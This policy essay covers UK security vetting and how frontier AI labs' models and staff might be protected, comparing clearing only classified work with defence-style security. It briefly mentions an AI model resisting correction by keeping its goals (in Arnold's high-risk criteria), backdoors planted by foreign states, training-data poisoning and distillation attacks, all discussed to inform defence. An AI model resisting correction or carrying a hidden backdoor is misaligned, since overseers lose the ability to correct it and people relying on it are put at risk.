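### Who makes the decision

UKSV makes the enquiries, and the department that wants the person's work is responsible for the risk of giving them access. The final decision may rest with UKSV, with that department, or with a security unit that acts for several departments.

Few people outside government paid attention to this arrangement until April 2026. The press then revealed that Foreign Office officials had granted DV to Peter Mandelson, a Labour politician, against UKSV's recommendation, so that he could become ambassador to the United States. Hughes, Corbett and Cahill (2026) reported in *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting recommendation* that the Foreign Office's top civil servant, Olly Robbins, lost his job over the affair.

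The officials had acted within their department's powers. According to Cabinet Office evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office had a special status under which UKSV only made recommendations to it. The Cabinet Office considered this arrangement a practical way to handle the volume of vetting, since nearly every Foreign Office post requires DV. UKSV gave the department a level of concern and a recommendation, neither of which was binding. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, said in the *Security Vetting Debate* (2026) that the concern could be low, moderate or high, and the recommendation could be approval, approval with risk management, or denial. In Mandelson's case the concern was high, according to *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a Foreign Office letter.

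The same letter confirmed that Mandelson had received a "Fit and Proper Person" exemption before he had clearance. An MP later asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received such exemptions in 2025. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026), that the government does not comment on security matters.

On 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV. It then extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge, finished reviewing the vetting system, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the Cabinet Secretary's letter to MPs, *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB, Cabinet Secretary* (2026). Ministers said only a few other organisations had the same right, but did not name them. An MP asked which departments could grant DV against UKSV's advice, but the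 parliamentary session ended before the government answered, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

The scandal has therefore only partly changed who decides, and perhaps only temporarily. While the suspension lasts, a department cannot clear someone against UKSV's recommendation, but it still chooses the level of vetting for each post and owns the risk. Dan Jarvis, answering for the Cabinet Office in June 2026, told MPs in *Public Appointments* (2026) that the relevant department remained accountable for appointments and their vetting risks. Most contractors' staff will probably notice no difference, because few organisations could overrule UKSV before the suspension. But those few can no longer clear a lab's researcher over UKSV's objections.

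A permanent rule will have to wait for the Fulford review. In a letter dated 8 May, the Cabinet Secretary expected the review to take about two months. In October the government declined to respond to the Foreign Affairs Committee's recommendations on vetting because it was waiting for Fulford's report, according to the committee's *Mandelson report* (2026). Fulford's report was still unpublished on 26 November, when the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, complained in *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026) that its absence was delaying reform.

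### Refusal and appeal

An engineer who fails vetting will learn the result, but not necessarily the reasons. The decision-maker indicates its concerns where it can, but may withhold them for reasons of national security or confidentiality. A refusal would keep her off work that requires the clearance, but would not stop the lab from employing her to work on commercial models unless her job depended on clearance.

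Every organisation that makes vetting decisions must have an internal appeal process. Its employees and contractors can use it, as can people employed by a contractor, such as a lab's engineer on a defence project. Job applicants who have not received an offer cannot appeal. Some organisations offer a second, more senior review if the first appeal fails.

If she loses the internal appeal, she should receive as full an explanation as security allows. She then has 28 days to tell the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel that she intends to appeal. This gives individuals better protection than companies, which have no stated right of appeal if refused FSC.

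Nobody outside government can say how often people need these procedures. Jarvis declined in *Cabinet Office* (2026) to say how many DV applicants in 2025 had been cleared, cleared with risk management, or refused, on the ground that the numbers could prejudice national security. A lab planning a classified project therefore has no published refusal rate to help it decide how many candidates to put forward.

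### Companies that sponsor their own staff

A lab with many vetted engineers may prefer to sponsor new ones itself rather than ask a department each time. It can do so if it holds Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), an accreditation that ISAC also grants. An accredited company receives an account on the vetting system, through which it can sponsor its own employees and people elsewhere in its supply chain. In return, it must look after vetted staff to the standard the government applies to its own.

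The policy, HM Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), requires every company with FSC to have IPSA, but a company can have IPSA without FSC. For example, a lab might send 30 engineers to work on SECRET systems inside Ministry of Defence buildings. The lab would have no grounds for FSC, but someone would still have to open the engineers' applications for SC, deal with changes in their circumstances and arrange their reviews. Without IPSA, the lab would depend on the ministry to sponsor each person it wanted to add to the project.

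To apply, a company without FSC must have a real need to supply vetted staff for classified contracts. It must also meet these conditions:

- It is registered at Companies House and runs its vetting operations in the UK.
- It has a contract with the Ministry of Defence, a company in the ministry's supply chain, or a foreign or international equivalent.
- It has at least 20 vetted people, or expects to within three years of meeting the standards.
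- At least one director is British and lives in the UK, though some contracting authorities may want a British majority.
- Its Board Level Contact and Personnel Security Controller meet the same nationality rule as under FSC and have at least SC.

A lab whose only classified contract was with the Home Office would not qualify, so the Home Office would have to sponsor its staff. The minimum of 20 people is also hard to reconcile with the rule that every FSC company must have IPSA, because a small cleared site may have only a few vetted employees.

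ISAC checks the whole board before it considers how the company manages its staff. The company must then show that it assesses the risk from insiders, trains staff in security, controls foreign travel and has a disciplinary policy for poor security behaviour. It must keep its register of vetted people on an accredited computer system. It must also decide which behaviour it will monitor, how it will use the information, and what it will do if someone appears suspicious or vulnerable to coercion. ISAC scores the company against unpublished criteria, reviews it every year and asks for fresh evidence every three years.

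Some of the continuing duties would particularly affect a lab that grows fast and raises money abroad. A List X company must immediately report any proposal for a foreign investor to buy 5% or more of its stock, any change to its executive board, and the appointment of anyone without British nationality to a post that could influence its vetted staff.

The policy describes accreditation as "a privilege and not a right". The government can withdraw it at any time, and the company cannot appeal. The contracting authority would then have to sponsor any further vetting.

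### Delays and capacity

In 2022 UKSV fell far short of its targets, which were to complete 85% of DV cases within 95 days and 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days. The National Audit Office found that it completed only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, rising to 54% by November. For CTC and SC cases, the figure fell to 15% in September and recovered to 36% in November. Almost a third of DV cases in 2022–23 took more than 180 days, compared with fewer than 4% in 2019–20.

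Demand had risen after the pandemic, by 57% for DV and 60% for CTC and SC in a single year. In November 2022 UKSV had the equivalent of 877 full-time staff but estimated that it needed 1,145 to meet demand. Its old computer system also broke down regularly, sometimes stopping all work. Some DV applicants found other jobs and dropped out before UKSV had finished vetting them.

UKSV recovered partly by postponing renewals. From July 2022 it extended most existing DV clearances by a year so it could concentrate on new applicants. The average time for a new DV case fell from 177 days in April to 98 in November, while the average time for a renewal rose from 190 days to 255. Both UKSV and the departments it served recognised that postponing renewals carried a security risk, because people kept their access to TOP SECRET material for longer without a full review.

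These figures are four years old, and the service has probably improved since. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office told MPs that UKSV had stabilised, and it abandoned the long-delayed programme to redesign vetting (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme*). In December 2025 Jarvis told Parliament that UKSV had consistently met its targets since April 2024 (*Government Departments*, 2025).

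The government no longer gives enough detail for anyone to check how long vetting takes. In November 2025 an MP asked for the average time taken at each level. Jarvis's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025), said that UKSV was meeting its targets for every type of clearance, but gave no times. When another MP asked in April 2026 about the longest waits of the previous two years, Jarvis again said that UKSV was meeting its targets, and added that releasing detailed performance data could prejudice national security.

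UKSV sets its targets in consultation with the departments that use it and regularly reviews them, so meeting the targets today may not mean what it would have meant in 2022. In April 2022, for example, it raised the target for DV renewals from 95 days to 200. Without knowing the current targets, a lab cannot tell from the ministers' answers whether to allow three months or seven for a DV case.

Vetting lab employees would probably not overwhelm the system. Between 2018–19 and the National Audit Office's investigation, UKSV handled an average of 17,900 DV cases and 164,700 CTC and SC cases a year. Putting 1,000 lab employees through DV in a year would add less than 6% to the DV caseload, and putting them through SC would add less than 1% to the combined CTC and SC caseload. Individual cases could still be slow. Jarvis told Parliament that the time depends on the level of clearance and the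 complexity of a person's background. Researchers who have lived and worked in several countries may therefore have to wait longer than most.

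## The case for clearing only classified work at AI labs

Under the current rules, a frontier AI lab needs clearance only for sites that hold material at SECRET or above and for staff whose work brings them close to it. Nobody seems to have argued at length for this arrangement at AI labs, so the case for it has to come from the policy itself.

### Reasons to leave the rest of a lab alone

Clearing only the staff and rooms needed for classified work costs much less than clearing a whole company. Jarvis (2026) said in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* that Anthropic was expanding its British operations to make room for 800 employees. If a lab of that size had one SECRET contract that needed 20 engineers, vetting everyone would mean 40 times as many applications, mostly for people who would never handle government files. The lab would also have to pay for stronger access controls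 on every floor.

The government already has inspectors, standard contract terms and a vetting service, and can use them without a new Act of Parliament. It is less certain how well they suit AI. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI in defence, warns that traditional ways of managing security risk may be inadequate because AI changes so fast. It calls for continuous monitoring, whereas ISAC visits a SECRET site only every two years.

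Much of labs' work with British officials is research that both sides intend to publish. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share data and ideas and to publish together, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. One of their first subjects is checking a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe the joint work as foundational research on security and safety. Other labs and universities can build on such work only if they can read it. If the government treated everything at a lab as SECRET, only cleared people with a need to know could see the drafts.

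Limiting clearance to classified work also makes clear who is responsible for each risk. Under the Ministry of Defence's FSC policy, the department that places a contract is responsible for the classified material, gives security advice about it and leads the investigation after a breach. The lab is responsible for its own models. If the government cleared the whole company, officials would have to approve how the lab protected commercial models that no department had ordered, and after a theft the lab and the government could each blame the other.

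### How labs work with the government now

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier labs. The memoranda are voluntary, have no legal force, and contain nothing about security clearance, classified material or the protection of model weights.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, mainly concerns public services. It also continues Anthropic's research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and lists supply chain security for advanced AI as a subject for later work, without giving details. Anthropic says DSIT has since chosen it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will first help people find jobs and training, which probably involves nothing above OFFICIAL.

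The second agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), dates from July and comes closer to secret work. It allows for joint projects in areas including justice, defence and security, and for a new programme to share technical information with AISI, but it sets no terms for protecting that information.

Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December, the lab will give AISI priority access to its frontier models for 36 months. It will also explore with the government how AI could find and remove cyber threats on a national scale. The memorandum's only rules on handling information concern data protection. DSIT signed it with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so if the work ever required FSC, the government would probably have to place the contract with a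 British subsidiary.

A memorandum could not bring a lab into the classified system, because that takes a tender or contract. Labs may also have undisclosed classified contracts. The lack of any mention of clearance in the three memoranda therefore shows only that DSIT did not make it a general condition of working together.

When AISI tests a model, the lab gives officials access to its technology and usually doesn't need to see government secrets. Jarvis said in April 2026 that AISI had tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. By October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Such testing does not in itself require the lab to have FSC. But if AISI wanted to ask a model classified questions, about weapons for example, the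 questions and answers would pass through the computers running the model. AISI would then need a cleared site or a copy of the model on a government system.

In the same speech, Jarvis asked frontier labs to help the government develop AI that could find and fix weaknesses in the country's most critical networks faster than any human. He argued that buying finished products would not be enough. He said the labs had engineers and commercial speed, while the government had "sovereign classified intelligence" about threats. Engineers who used that intelligence would need vetting, and a lab that stored it at SECRET would need FSC, though he did not mention either requirement.

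The accompanying press release, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, does not mention clearance either. It invites businesses in general to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. Signatories must make cyber security a board responsibility, join a free government warning service and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. These steps alone would not make a company fit to store SECRET documents.

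In October the government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). The sum appears to combine £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, both listed in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a new biosecurity laboratory (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*).

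Some of this work could need a high classification for a short time. The Cabinet Office announced that two pilots with frontier AI had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. A list of unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker, but the same list may be harmless a month later. The government's guidance *Working at SECRET* allows for such changes and makes the creator of the information responsible for reclassifying it. Controls on the information can end when the danger does, which would be much harder with controls on a whole company.

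### A cleared room in a London office

Suppose the lab that adapts its model to find military vehicles in satellite photographs trained the original model in a rented American data centre and has offices in London, Edinburgh and San Francisco. The Ministry of Defence wants the lab to use SECRET images, so the London site obtains FSC and the lab sets aside one room there for the project.

An engineer copies the original weights onto the room's computers, which have no connection to the lab's ordinary network. The ministry delivers the images. Engineers with Security Check (SC) clearance train the copy on some of the images, test it on the rest and record the results. They then deliver the adapted model to the ministry.

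| Item | Do the contract's SECRET terms apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Yes | The ministry supplied them as SECRET |
| Adapted weights | Yes | The engineers used SECRET data to produce them |
| Outputs | Usually | They may show what the images contain or what the model misses |
| Training and test logs | Usually | They may contain details of images or a record of the model's errors |
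| Original weights | No | The lab produced them before the contract, without government data |
| Main training code | No | The lab wrote it for its own business, though the terms may cover code written for the project |
| Edinburgh and San Francisco offices | No | No SECRET material goes there |

The Ministry of Defence requires a model developed with classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data. The lab therefore cannot avoid the SECRET terms by arguing that nobody could recover an image from the adapted weights. Officials must also consider whether the combined data justifies a higher classification. A thousand SECRET photographs might together reveal which places British intelligence watches most closely. The adapted weights could then be classified TOP SECRET, and the lab could no longer keep them in a room cleared only for SECRET.

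The lab might still own the intellectual property in the adapted weights. Under the ministry's AI policy, contracts should settle who owns the data, algorithms and models. *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a separate government programme in which British AI start-ups and smaller firms keep the intellectual property they create. A lab with similar terms could own the adapted model but not be free to take it out of the room.

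If the lab merged the adapted weights into its next commercial model, that model would have to be SECRET too. To avoid this, the lab has to keep the adapted weights separate from its commercial models and repeat the adaptation whenever it wants the Ministry of Defence to have a newer version. Each update also requires more testing, because the ministry requires checks on both old and new behaviour, in case the model has lost an ability.

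When the contract ends, the lab must give up the SECRET material but can keep selling the original model. Its engineers will still remember what they learned. The Ministry of Defence bars suppliers from passing on information from a classified contract to anyone who lacks the right clearance, a need to know or authority to work on it. An engineer who discovered a better training method during classified work might have to ask the ministry before describing it to colleagues outside the project.

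### Running the model on government premises

The ministry could instead have the lab deliver a copy of the original weights to a government site, where vetted engineers would adapt it. The lab's own offices might then not need an FSC. DEFCON 76, a standard condition that the Ministry of Defence includes in all contracts for work at its establishments, would require the engineers to follow the site's security rules.

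According to the trade association techUK (2026), SECRET and TOP SECRET data often need systems that the government runs itself. These can be expensive. In *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025), officials who run language models on their own department's platform describe cost as one of their biggest challenges, because the models need powerful chips. They save money by sharing the equipment among teams. A SECRET system would have fewer users to share the cost, and a frontier model might need far more chips than the models departments usually run themselves.

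The lab would have to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable asset. A SECRET government system may well be safer than the lab's own network, but every extra copy is another target for thieves.

American defence officials have been moving in this direction. The Pentagon plans to train copies of companies' models in a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. It would remain the sole owner of the data, and company employees would receive clearance to see any of it only in rare cases. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy at Google and OpenAI, saw a risk that a model shared across the whole department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance. Governments therefore still need to control who uses a model after moving it into their own buildings.

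A lab can also supply the government through another contractor. Palantir, a defence technology company, partnered with Anthropic to host Claude models inside secure American military networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In Britain, the Cabinet Office announced that the defence company Arondite won a £3.1 million contract in December 2026 for a system that will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the software around them. In this arrangement, the contractor that builds and runs the system may need FSC, while the lab supplies only a model.

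A second winner, Doubleword, will run open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure. Anyone can download these models' weights, so the government needs to protect only versions adapted with classified data. Clearing only the classified work therefore suits this case well.

### The original weights outside the room

Clearing only classified work is a much worse fit for a lab that keeps its weights secret. A spy who could not enter the cleared room in London could try the American data centre instead, and might steal a model far more valuable than the ministry's photographs. That model would lack only what the adapted copy had learned from the SECRET images.

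A defender of the present policy could reply that the government should protect what it owns and leave companies to protect the rest. A firm that makes SECRET parts for fighter aircraft does not have to guard its civilian products to the same standard. An AI lab has a strong commercial interest in keeping its weights from competitors, and probably understands its own systems better than a visiting inspector.

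This reply works well for losses that fall on the lab, but a stolen model could also help an attacker harm people unconnected with the lab, which has much less reason to spend money protecting them. The government also increasingly relies on models it does not own. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament that the concentration of AI development in a few overseas countries made it harder to combine the capabilities Britain wanted with "the assurance and freedom of action we need", as Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal. Pollard said the government was managing the problem by cooperating with allies, engaging with industry, and investing in domestic capability and skills.

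The Ministry of Defence sets some security requirements for suppliers beyond their classified work. Its cyber security standard, as clarified in *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026), covers a supplier's business-critical operations across the whole legal entity, whatever the contract is for. An operation is business-critical if its loss or compromise would have a material adverse effect on the supplier's ability to operate. The ministry sets one of four levels of protection according to the risk.

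The standard might therefore cover the systems that hold a lab's original weights, but the supplier decides which operations are critical and has to justify its choice. A lab could argue that it would still have its model after a thief copied it, and could keep serving customers. Certification also covers only the legal entity that the assessors examine. If a British subsidiary signed the contract and its American parent kept the weights, the subsidiary's certificate would not cover the parent unless the certification authority approved an arrangement for the whole group.

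The Ministry of Defence also has to worry about tampering. If someone corrupted the original model during training, the lab would bring the fault into the cleared room with the weights. The ministry therefore requires its teams to document the source of all training and test data, and to understand the known weaknesses of any existing model before they reuse it. A lab that trained its model on a large part of the public internet would struggle to document all of that data.

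Someone who favours clearing only classified work could accept both sets of rules, since the ministry can make them conditions of doing business with it. A lab that sold nothing to the ministry would not have to follow them, however dangerous its models were.

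## The case for securing whole AI labs like defence contractors

Some American writers on security want the government to protect the most capable AI models as it protects secret weapons, whether or not their owner has a government contract. This would reverse much of the present treatment of the lab that adapts its model to find military vehicles. The original weights, the main training code and the rented American data centre would all need strong protection, and securing the SECRET room in London would be a small part of the work.

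### What a stolen model could do

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compares frontier labs to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. Arnold is a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, and his article appeared in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks. He fears that China could develop artificial general intelligence before the United States, perhaps with the help of espionage or sabotage, and so gain "a strategic monopoly on global power".

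The case for strong security doesn't depend on a forecast that large, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws would already be useful to a hostile state's hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of frontier labs, puts the usual time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. AI probably explains only part of that fall.

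The same essay points out that the most dangerous models may be ones that no customer ever sees. Labs keep versions without safeguards for safety tests, and some train versions to be as dangerous as possible to learn what a malicious user might achieve. A thief who took one would have no safeguards to remove. The British government would probably never buy such a model, so rules that depend on a contract would tend not to cover it.

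Model weights may lose their value sooner than a weapon design, which weakens the comparison between them. Submarine drawings may be useful to a rival for decades, while better models may overtake a stolen one within a year or two. But the thief could use the stolen model immediately and study it to improve their own models.

### Why labs might not protect themselves

Arnold relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, which called the leading labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". It described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at about the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. At that level, they could probably stop criminal gangs but not the most capable states.

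A lab has good commercial reasons to guard its weights. In its plan for protecting AI systems, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why a lab would still not buy better security. The first is that the lab suffers only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The lab's profits are unaffected until the war begins.

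The second reason is competition. A lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not, even if all of them would prefer to be more secure. A rule that applied to every leading lab would remove much of this disadvantage, at least among labs in the same country.

This is the strongest part of the case, because it would hold even if AI advanced more slowly than Arnold expects. It also counters the argument that a lab understands its own systems better than any government inspector, because the lab may know what is wrong and still decide that fixing it isn't worth the money.

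### Arnold's tiers

Arnold wants different rules for different AI companies. He would require only minimal public disclosure for low-risk models. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish information about them and evaluate their safety. The state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms.

Under Arnold's proposal, high-risk models would need "military-grade governance". The government would audit the data centres that held them and create a new classification system that treated both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting and clearance, continuous security training and a programme to detect insider threats. Officials would decide which models were high-risk by looking at abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, and at whether a model kept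 its goals when someone tried to change them. Lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would settle the details together.

Arnold was arguing against two lighter approaches. Some people in industry and government thought labs already had enough reason to behave responsibly, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed requiring labs to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold, who has written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy, values disclosure but does not think it can stop spies.

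He calls the spending a "strategic co-investment" by the government that would strengthen the leading labs financially, but he does not give a total or say how the state and the labs would split the cost.

### The Institute for Progress plan

IFP's aim is more cautious than Arnold's. It wants the United States to spend two or three years developing the means to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, so that the country could protect its models from the most capable states if necessary. The government could later require labs to use these defences, pay them to do so, or let them choose. IFP calls this "optionality" and argues that preparing the tools would not in itself slow AI development.

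The plan would have officials and companies do the following:

- **Staff.** American security agencies would develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive AI systems. This might need changes to employment law.
- **Access to weights.** Labs would receive technical help to harden every route to the weights, including those their own employees use, and to limit how fast data can leave.
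- **Software and hardware.** Government research agencies would pay for ways to find and replace insecure code, and for chips that resist tampering. The Department of Commerce would trace where components come from.
- **Data centres.** The government would study what an SL5 data centre required, build small prototypes that could run models but not train them, and then build full-scale ones. It would own these, and private partners would help to run them.
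- **Simulated attacks.** Every quarter, the intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command would attack strategically important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. Labs would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.
- **Intelligence.** The agencies would warn labs about foreign threats and speed up security clearances for the employees who needed to read the warnings.

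IFP expects the full-scale data centres alone to cost tens of billions of dollars. It calls for the public and private sectors to build them together but doesn't specify how they would split the cost. The government would fund much of the research.

Neither proposal would necessarily require a lab to vet everyone it employs. IFP would screen people with access to sensitive systems, and Arnold's strictest rules would apply only to work on high-risk models. A British office with 800 employees might therefore need to put forward a few hundred of them for vetting, many more than the 20 engineers on one SECRET contract. Better technical controls could reduce that number by limiting how many people can copy the weights.

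### The nearest British equivalents

Both proposals assume American agencies, laws and budgets. The British clearance system has counterparts to several of the measures, but nearly all of these counterparts depend on classified work.

| Proposed measure | Nearest British arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vet staff with access to sensitive models (Arnold, IFP) | SC or DV through UKSV | A sponsor for people who do only commercial work |
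| Train staff and watch for insider threats (Arnold) | The standards a company must meet for IPSA | Any duty on a lab that supplies no vetted staff |
| Audit data centres (Arnold) | ISAC's visits to sites with FSC | Visits to sites that hold only commercial models |
| Treat models and methods as state secrets (Arnold) | SECRET and TOP SECRET under the GSCP | No equivalent for models a lab builds for its own business |
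| Build government-owned data centres for frontier models (IFP) | Secure government systems that can run a copy of a lab's model | No equivalent for protecting a lab's own training and commercial work |
| Attack labs' systems every quarter to test them (IFP) | ISAC's inspections and advice | No equivalent in the clearance scheme |
| Speed up clearances so that labs can receive intelligence (IFP) | Vetting sponsored by a department | A special route for AI labs |
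| Share the cost (Arnold, IFP) | Loans of security equipment, and bids that include security costs | Public money to secure commercial models |

Vetting would be the easiest measure to copy, because UKSV already carries out the same checks for other employers. Secure data centres would be the hardest, and the money the British government has announced for AI cyber defence is for other purposes and would in any case cover only a tiny part of their cost. A small prototype data centre that ran models without training them would be more realistic for the UK. It could hold a lab's most dangerous internal models while British researchers tested them, though the original copies might still be in an American data centre with weaker security.

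### What American law requires

Part of the whole-lab view became US law on 18 December 2025 through the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a section of the annual defence authorisation act. It directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires, and then to change the procurement rules so that contractors must follow it.

The framework must deal with theft, tampering, poisoned training data and counterfeit parts, among other risks. Its requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. It must prioritise the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems", which the government itself uses for work such as intelligence, military command and handling classified information.

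The Act's definition of the protected technology includes any AI system the department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, such as source code, training data, algorithms and model weights. If the Pentagon bought the model that finds military vehicles, the framework could cover the original weights, even though the lab had trained them at its own expense. Britain's SECRET terms, by contrast, would apply only to the adapted copy.

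The section still applies only to companies contracted to develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so a lab that sold the department nothing would have no duties under it. It also would not generally cover the internal models that *Closing the AI Security Gap* raises concerns about, since the department has not acquired them.

Section 1513 does not mention security clearances for contractors' employees. It names insider threats only within the Defense Department's own workforce, although the framework could go further. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development and, as far as practicable, tailor the rules narrowly to what each contractor does. A lab could use both provisions to argue against a demand to vet most of its researchers.

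ARI is an advocacy group that lobbied for the section. Its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that the section gives companies a market incentive to guard against model theft. That incentive may be weak for the largest labs. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by March 2026. A lab of that size could give up such a contract if the security rules cost too much, though it might not want to lose the government's goodwill.

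### A framework without a deadline

The Act sets no date for finishing the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, or by 16 June 2026 according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). A later Washington Examiner opinion article, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that this deadline had passed. There is no public sign that the department has completed the framework.

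The programme it is supposed to build on is also under review. Congress told the department to extend existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due to start in November, and began a review of the whole programme. It wanted to reduce costs and make it easier for smaller companies to compete. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase. In September the department was still reviewing contractors' comments, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

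Most of the other American measures rely on labs to cooperate. Arnold had supported a bill directing the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-making, to write a security playbook for AI. According to PYMNTS, a Senate version covered the protection of model weights, insider threats, network access and counterintelligence. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) adopted a similar idea in more general terms. It directs the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, but labs do not have to follow it.

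The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) comes closest to offering the help IFP wanted. Issued in June, it gave officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. A lab could receive some of the benefits of being a defence contractor without accepting the duties. The government may help companies vet staff, test their defences and protect data centres, and may offer technical support like that given to defence manufacturers.

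Members of Congress still prefer reporting and advice to binding security standards. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed guidance on vetting and insider threats for AI contractors, with a clause saying that no contractor had to adopt any of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed three-year pilot in which the NSA would share threat intelligence with frontier developers.

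*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would impose more on the largest suppliers, those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department who could access their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report a theft of weights within 72 hours. But the bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so the Pentagon would learn more about a lab's weaknesses without gaining a new power to make the lab fix them.

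### Strong protection without FSC

If the weights are as dangerous as Arnold believes, every data centre that holds them needs strong defences, whether or not it also has SECRET files. That argument supports strong protection, but FSC is only one way to try to achieve it. A regulator could require guards, locked rooms, restricted access and regular tests without treating the weights as government secrets. IFP's own precedent for screening staff is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants. Congress likewise chose to build on a cyber security scheme for unclassified information, although the United States has a separate system for clearing contractors' sites to hold classified material.

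National security vetting would be the hardest part of the defence system to replace, because a lab cannot search MI5's records when it checks an applicant. If foreign intelligence services are trying to recruit a lab's employees, the state may know something about an applicant that the lab could never discover. Employees also need clearance to read classified warnings about who is targeting them. Both are good reasons to vet the people who can copy or change the weights, but they do not require the government to classify the weights or accredit the whole site.

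Other parts of the defence system suit labs less well. IFP wants to harden the software through which people use the weights and to limit how fast data can leave. An ISAC advisor with long experience of factories and document stores might not know how to judge either control. IFP also wants a serious simulated attack every three months, far more often than ISAC visits.

Classification could also interfere with a lab's business in ways that Arnold doesn't explain. A lab makes money by letting the public use its models. The government might avoid this problem by classifying the weights but not the answers, just as the Ministry of Defence may let people see the outside of a radio whose frequency is SECRET. Unlike the outside of the radio, however, a model's answers reveal something about the model itself. In a distillation attack, a rival collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains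 another model to imitate them. The White House memorandum names this as a threat, and keeping the weights in a locked room would not stop it.

Treating training methods as state secrets would also obstruct the research that labs publish with AISI. Researchers who found a weakness might be unable to warn another lab unless its staff had clearance. Arnold would apply this secrecy mainly to high-risk models, but those are the models that outside safety researchers most need to understand.

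Employees might object as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports stronger security but warns that plans that ignore the burden on staff will cause more delay. It recommends that labs ask employees how new controls would affect their work and where they would be willing to work. A lab could lose some of its best researchers if it introduced DV interviews and ended remote work for everyone near a frontier model. It could lose far fewer if it gave most of them a restricted way to run experiments and let only a small vetted group handle the weights directly.

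### Whether a familiar system would be quicker

A supporter of FSC could accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the government should use the scheme because it already exists. Arnold warns that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. A new regulator would need staff, premises and probably an Act of Parliament before it could inspect a lab.

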